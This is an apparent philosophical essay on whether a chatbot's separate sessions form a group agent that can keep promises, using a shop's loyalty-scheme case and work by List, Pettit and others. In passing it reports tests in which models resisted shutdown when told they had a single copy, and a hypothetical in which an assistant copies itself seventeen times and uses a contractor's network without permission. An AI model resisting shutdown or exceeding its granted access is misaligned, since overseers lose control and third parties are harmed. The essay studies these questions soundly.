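The charity still owed the playgroup a roof after all three trustees had retired. Perhaps the retailer's chatbot sessions belong to the chatbot as the trustees belonged to the charity, although sessions come and go much faster. If so, when Monday's session promised to flag the customer's case, it did so as a member of a group, and the group still owed her the flag on Thursday, when a different session answered.

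This idea is easily confused with the idea that the retailer is the group agent and the chatbot is one of its parts, like the returns desk. In that case the promise belongs to a company with staff, files and a bank account, and it doesn't matter how the sessions relate to one another, whereas treating the sessions as the group requires them to form an agent among themselves.

### Groups as a kind of AI

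List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that some AI systems are agents in the same sense in which he and Pettit had said well-organised groups are. He also suggests that a group agent is an AI system whose hardware is people and procedures instead of chips.

This comparison is between one company and one AI system, such as a driverless car. It doesn't show that many runs of the same system form something like a company, and List is strict about which collections count as group agents. On his view, we have reason to believe a collection is a group agent if we can't make sense of what it does without treating it as an agent. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't meet this test. Neither do workers on strike, although they coordinate, because the individual workers are still the agents.

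The sessions' behaviour doesn't seem to need this kind of explanation either. They answer alike because they run on the same weights, and each answer also depends on what the customer in that session typed. Someone who knew the weights and what each customer typed wouldn't predict the answers better by assuming the sessions shared a plan.

### Three answers about one coat

Suppose the shop has a loyalty scheme and the customer opens the chat window three times. In one session, the chatbot tells her that members can return a coat within 90 days of buying it. In another, it looks up her account and tells her she is a member. In a third, it tells her she can't return the coat she bought five weeks ago. If p is "she is a member" and q is "she can return the coat", the sessions contain the assertions "if p then q", "p" and "not q", which can't all be true.

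The trustees' votes over three meetings produced a similar contradiction. But the charity had a procedure that turned those votes into its decisions, so the contradiction was the charity's own, and anyone who read the minutes could have pointed it out. The sessions had no such procedure for turning their three answers into a group's view. Each session dealt with only one of the claims and received none of the other answers, so nothing in the sessions could detect the conflict or determine which answer to give up.

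If the customer had asked all three questions in one session, the model would have had its first two answers in the transcript when it generated the third, though it might still have contradicted them. Natangelo imagines a user whose saved notes mention favism, a condition that makes certain drugs dangerous. The chatbot suggests aspirin, the user objects, and the chatbot then suggests an antibiotic with the same kind of risk. The user's objection was at least in the transcript when the chatbot generated its next answer, whereas an objection in the third session about the coat can't enter the transcripts of the other two.

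The sessions are no more open to reproach than the public in Pettit's opinion poll example. The customer can reproach the shop because all three answers were given in its name, but that treats the shop, rather than the sessions, as the group.

### Why agreement isn't enough

If all three sessions had given the right answer, their agreement wouldn't have made them a group agent. Thirty pupils who learned long division from the same teacher will mostly get the same answer to a problem, even in separate rooms, because of what the teacher taught them. If they were working as a group, one pupil's answer could make another check her own.

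Although the trustees disagreed about the roof, Bill's vote helped decide what the charity would do, and Asha had to go along with the result. Monday's chatbot session did not affect Thursday's in this way.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical version of this point in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Each member has a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation. An agent is non-trivial if its policy would change in response to at least some changes elsewhere in the system. They prove that if each member's policy would stay the same whatever else changed, an accurate higher-level description can't treat those members together as a non-trivial agent. The proof assumes that this description doesn't treat different situations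 the group might respond to as the same, and that every change it allows for corresponds to some change among the members.

While the weights stay fixed, the sessions seem to meet the proof's main condition, because no other session changes how Thursday's session responds to a given text. But a single session meets that condition too, so by this standard a single session isn't a non-trivial agent either. Anyone who thinks a single session is an agent must be using a looser standard, and the proof doesn't settle whether the sessions together meet that standard.

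### Who would have made the joint commitment?

Gilbert's theory requires people to openly show one another that they are ready to act together, but it doesn't require a voting procedure. Sessions can't show one another this, because Monday's session ended before Thursday's began, and sessions that run at the same time have no channel between them. Nor can Thursday's session join in the way a new trustee joins the charity, because there is no existing group for it to join.

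New trustees have to think of the charity's old decisions as what "we" decided. The retailer could try to imitate this by instructing the model to write "we" about earlier sessions, but what a model writes about its relation to its copies depends on how someone has described the model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) assigned models different accounts of what they are. On one account, a model was its weights together with what they could reach, wherever they ran. Models given this account approved their replacement by an identical deployment in 75 to 100 percent of responses. In four of the five models tested, this account also led to fewer objections to deleting the weights than an account that identified the model with its weights alone.

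If Thursday's session wrote "we promised to flag your case", the "we" might only reflect its instructions. The session would also need information about the promise, which the word "we" doesn't provide.

People can authorise someone to commit them, but a session that hasn't started yet can't authorise the retailer to make the joint commitment on its behalf. The retailer can commit itself to making future sessions honour earlier answers, but that commitment would again be the retailer's.

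### Training and retraining

A defender of the sessions could reply that training is their common procedure. It turns an enormous number of examples into one set of weights, much as the trustees' vote turned three opinions into one decision. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare part of this process to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The developer rewards some answers and penalises others, and the model generalises from them, though not always as intended, just as the puppy may learn only to avoid the living room. On this view, training works rather like a charity's constitution, because it shapes in advance how every session will respond to an angry customer or a lost receipt. The proof about unchanging policies doesn't rule this out, since training changes the policy of every later session.

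This reply does show that sessions can share dispositions. If every session gives the same date for the French Revolution and defends it in the same way, it makes sense to talk about what the chatbot "thinks" without specifying a session. But a group's procedure takes in its members' judgements, and training couldn't take in the judgements of these sessions because it finished before they existed. Training is more like an upbringing. List compares the designer of an AI system to a parent, who helps to make an adult the person she is but remains a separate agent. Shared training doesn't by itself make the sessions a group agent, just as being raised by the same parents doesn't make siblings one.

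Even a perfect disposition to keep promises would not give Thursday's session any information about what Monday's session had promised, just as new trustees could not learn about the roof from the charity's constitution.

Retraining looks more like the collective revision that Pettit has in mind. The developer might read thousands of transcripts, notice that the model invents return periods, and train a new version that checks the policy page first. Mistakes in many sessions would then lead to a correction in all later ones. But retraining would correct only the model's tendency to invent return periods. Even if the new version never offered anyone 90 days again, the customer would still have no flag on her order, and she would not learn from the retraining that Monday's answer had been wrong.

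The developer's staff also decided what to correct, so the developer was the group that revised its view. If the retailer then switched to another company's model, the retraining would no longer affect its chatbot, but someone would still need to flag the customer's case.

### Counting AI agents for the law

Arbel and colleagues need to count AI agents because they want the law to deter AI systems from causing harm. In their story, set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

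They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who can be held responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into agents with stable goals so that a penalty affects the agent that did the harm. They use a Lockean theory to decide whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. On this theory, mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. By this standard, Monday's and Thursday's sessions are separate agents, if they are agents at all.

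But an example from Arbel and colleagues suggests a different way to count agents. Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one. The sessions might count as one agent in this sense if each pursued the goal of helping customers and it made no difference which of them achieved it.

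There is a little evidence that some models treat their copies this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt warned them that the computer held their only copy. The prompt also warned that they would never run again, so they may have been responding to the more alarming wording. Shared goals wouldn't solve the customer's problem anyway, because one session can still break a promise that it doesn't know another session has made.

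Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, its human owners would be on the public record, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other systems. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate.

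The law wouldn't have to decide in advance which systems belonged together. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste the money and computing power the managers need. A-corps that shared control carelessly would eventually run out of both. This prediction assumes managers that pursue goals over long periods, which a memoryless customer-service session can't do.

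If the customer had dealt with an A-corp on Monday, it would still have existed on Thursday, with its own money and perhaps its own records. The legal form would have provided these things, which the sessions lacked on their own. But the certificate could also leave her worse off. If Monday's session had promised the flag without using the certificate, the A-corp wouldn't have promised anything in law, and she might have had no way of knowing. Apparent authority protects people against such hidden limits, so a law on A-corps would need to either preserve that protection or make certificates easy for customers to check.

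### Giving the sessions a shared file

The case for a group agent is much stronger if the sessions share a record and divide the tasks. The retailer could run several instances of the model, one to answer customers, one to enter every promise in a case file, and one to compare new answers with the file and the policy page. If an answer conflicted with an earlier one, the software would send it back for correction or pass it to an employee. In the loyalty scheme example, the software would have sent the third answer back before the customer saw it.

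These instances could all have the same weights as the original sessions, but they are more like a group agent because the judgement of one affects what the others do and the system can repair its contradictions. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes more ambitious populations of language models, which have lasting memories, share tools and exchange messages in a common environment. It warns, in effect, against reading too much into their shared norms, which it attributes to what the models learned in training rather than to their agency.

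A shared record isn't enough to make a chatbot's sessions a group agent. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied AI agents that found a public wiki while OpenAI was testing them. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, but it could read what earlier agents had written. The agents soon developed common names and ways of phrasing messages, mostly by copying the page in front of them. Each page became fairly consistent, but the pages differed from one another. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a population that copies in this way has "no opinion of its own". They measured names and wording, not whether what the agents wrote was true. But an agent that merely copied the case file would repeat a false return period as readily as a true one.

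Sessions may also have a record and not use it. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave AI agents a file describing an invented identity, including its mission and its predecessor, which the software loaded at the start of every session. The agents named the predecessor in all 48 cases when asked for its name, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from. The omission was understandable because the second question didn't mention a predecessor. But a session might leave out a recorded promise in the same way if the customer asked only for a return label.

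Whether a group can be treated as a single agent also depends on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When a country's policy followed the median vote, their error was 88.6 percent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, their error was 9.3 percent larger, though random outcomes are hard to predict anyway. A shop whose return period depends on which chatbot session answers is more like a country where a random citizen decides.

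Even a well-organised set of instances couldn't refund a coat unless the shop gave it access to money and permission to spend it. The set would then resemble a department of the shop, and a customer it made a promise to would be dealing with the shop.

### The retailer as the group

The retailer can be a group agent regardless of how its chatbot works, because it has managers who make decisions and it can correct its staff when they contradict one another. The chatbot doesn't have to be a member of the group, since a company also works through things that aren't members, such as tills, order forms and filing systems. It is doubtful that a chatbot could be a member on Pettit's account, under which members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. List expects technology to blur the boundary between electronic and social agents, and a shop whose software answers customers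 while its staff handle the coats is a small example.

If the retailer is the group agent, an employee can look up the rules of the loyalty scheme, decide which of the three contradictory answers was wrong and tell the customer.

The company also had nearly everything it needed to keep Monday's promise. Its server may have held the transcript, the returns desk could flag a case, and Thursday's clerk didn't need to have worked on Monday. But nothing passed the promise from the transcript to the desk. The chatbot's software could have opened a ticket, which would have served the same purpose as the charity's minutes, or an employee could have searched the transcripts for promises on Monday evening. Either way, the clerk could have flagged the case on Tuesday.

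Nobody saw the promise, but that doesn't excuse the shop. List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and controls what it does. Whatever we think of its ability to judge, Thursday's session had neither the information nor reasonable access to it, while the shop had access because it could have read its own transcripts.

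List also suggests that an AI system's legal representatives could agree to take over responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that such agreements can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only by applying a kind of group responsibility that we can already justify on other grounds. The retailer doesn't need a special agreement to be responsible for its chatbot, because it put the chatbot on its website to deal with customers.

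It may be harder to find an employee to blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the law didn't seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks that in such cases we should hold the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals who carried out, authorised or designed what went wrong. A missing flag is trivial by comparison, but it can happen in a similar way. The programmer may have built the chat window exactly as the managers asked, and the clerk may have dealt with every ticket she received, while nobody had the job of checking what the chatbot promised. The retailer divided up the work, so it is responsible for leaving that job out.
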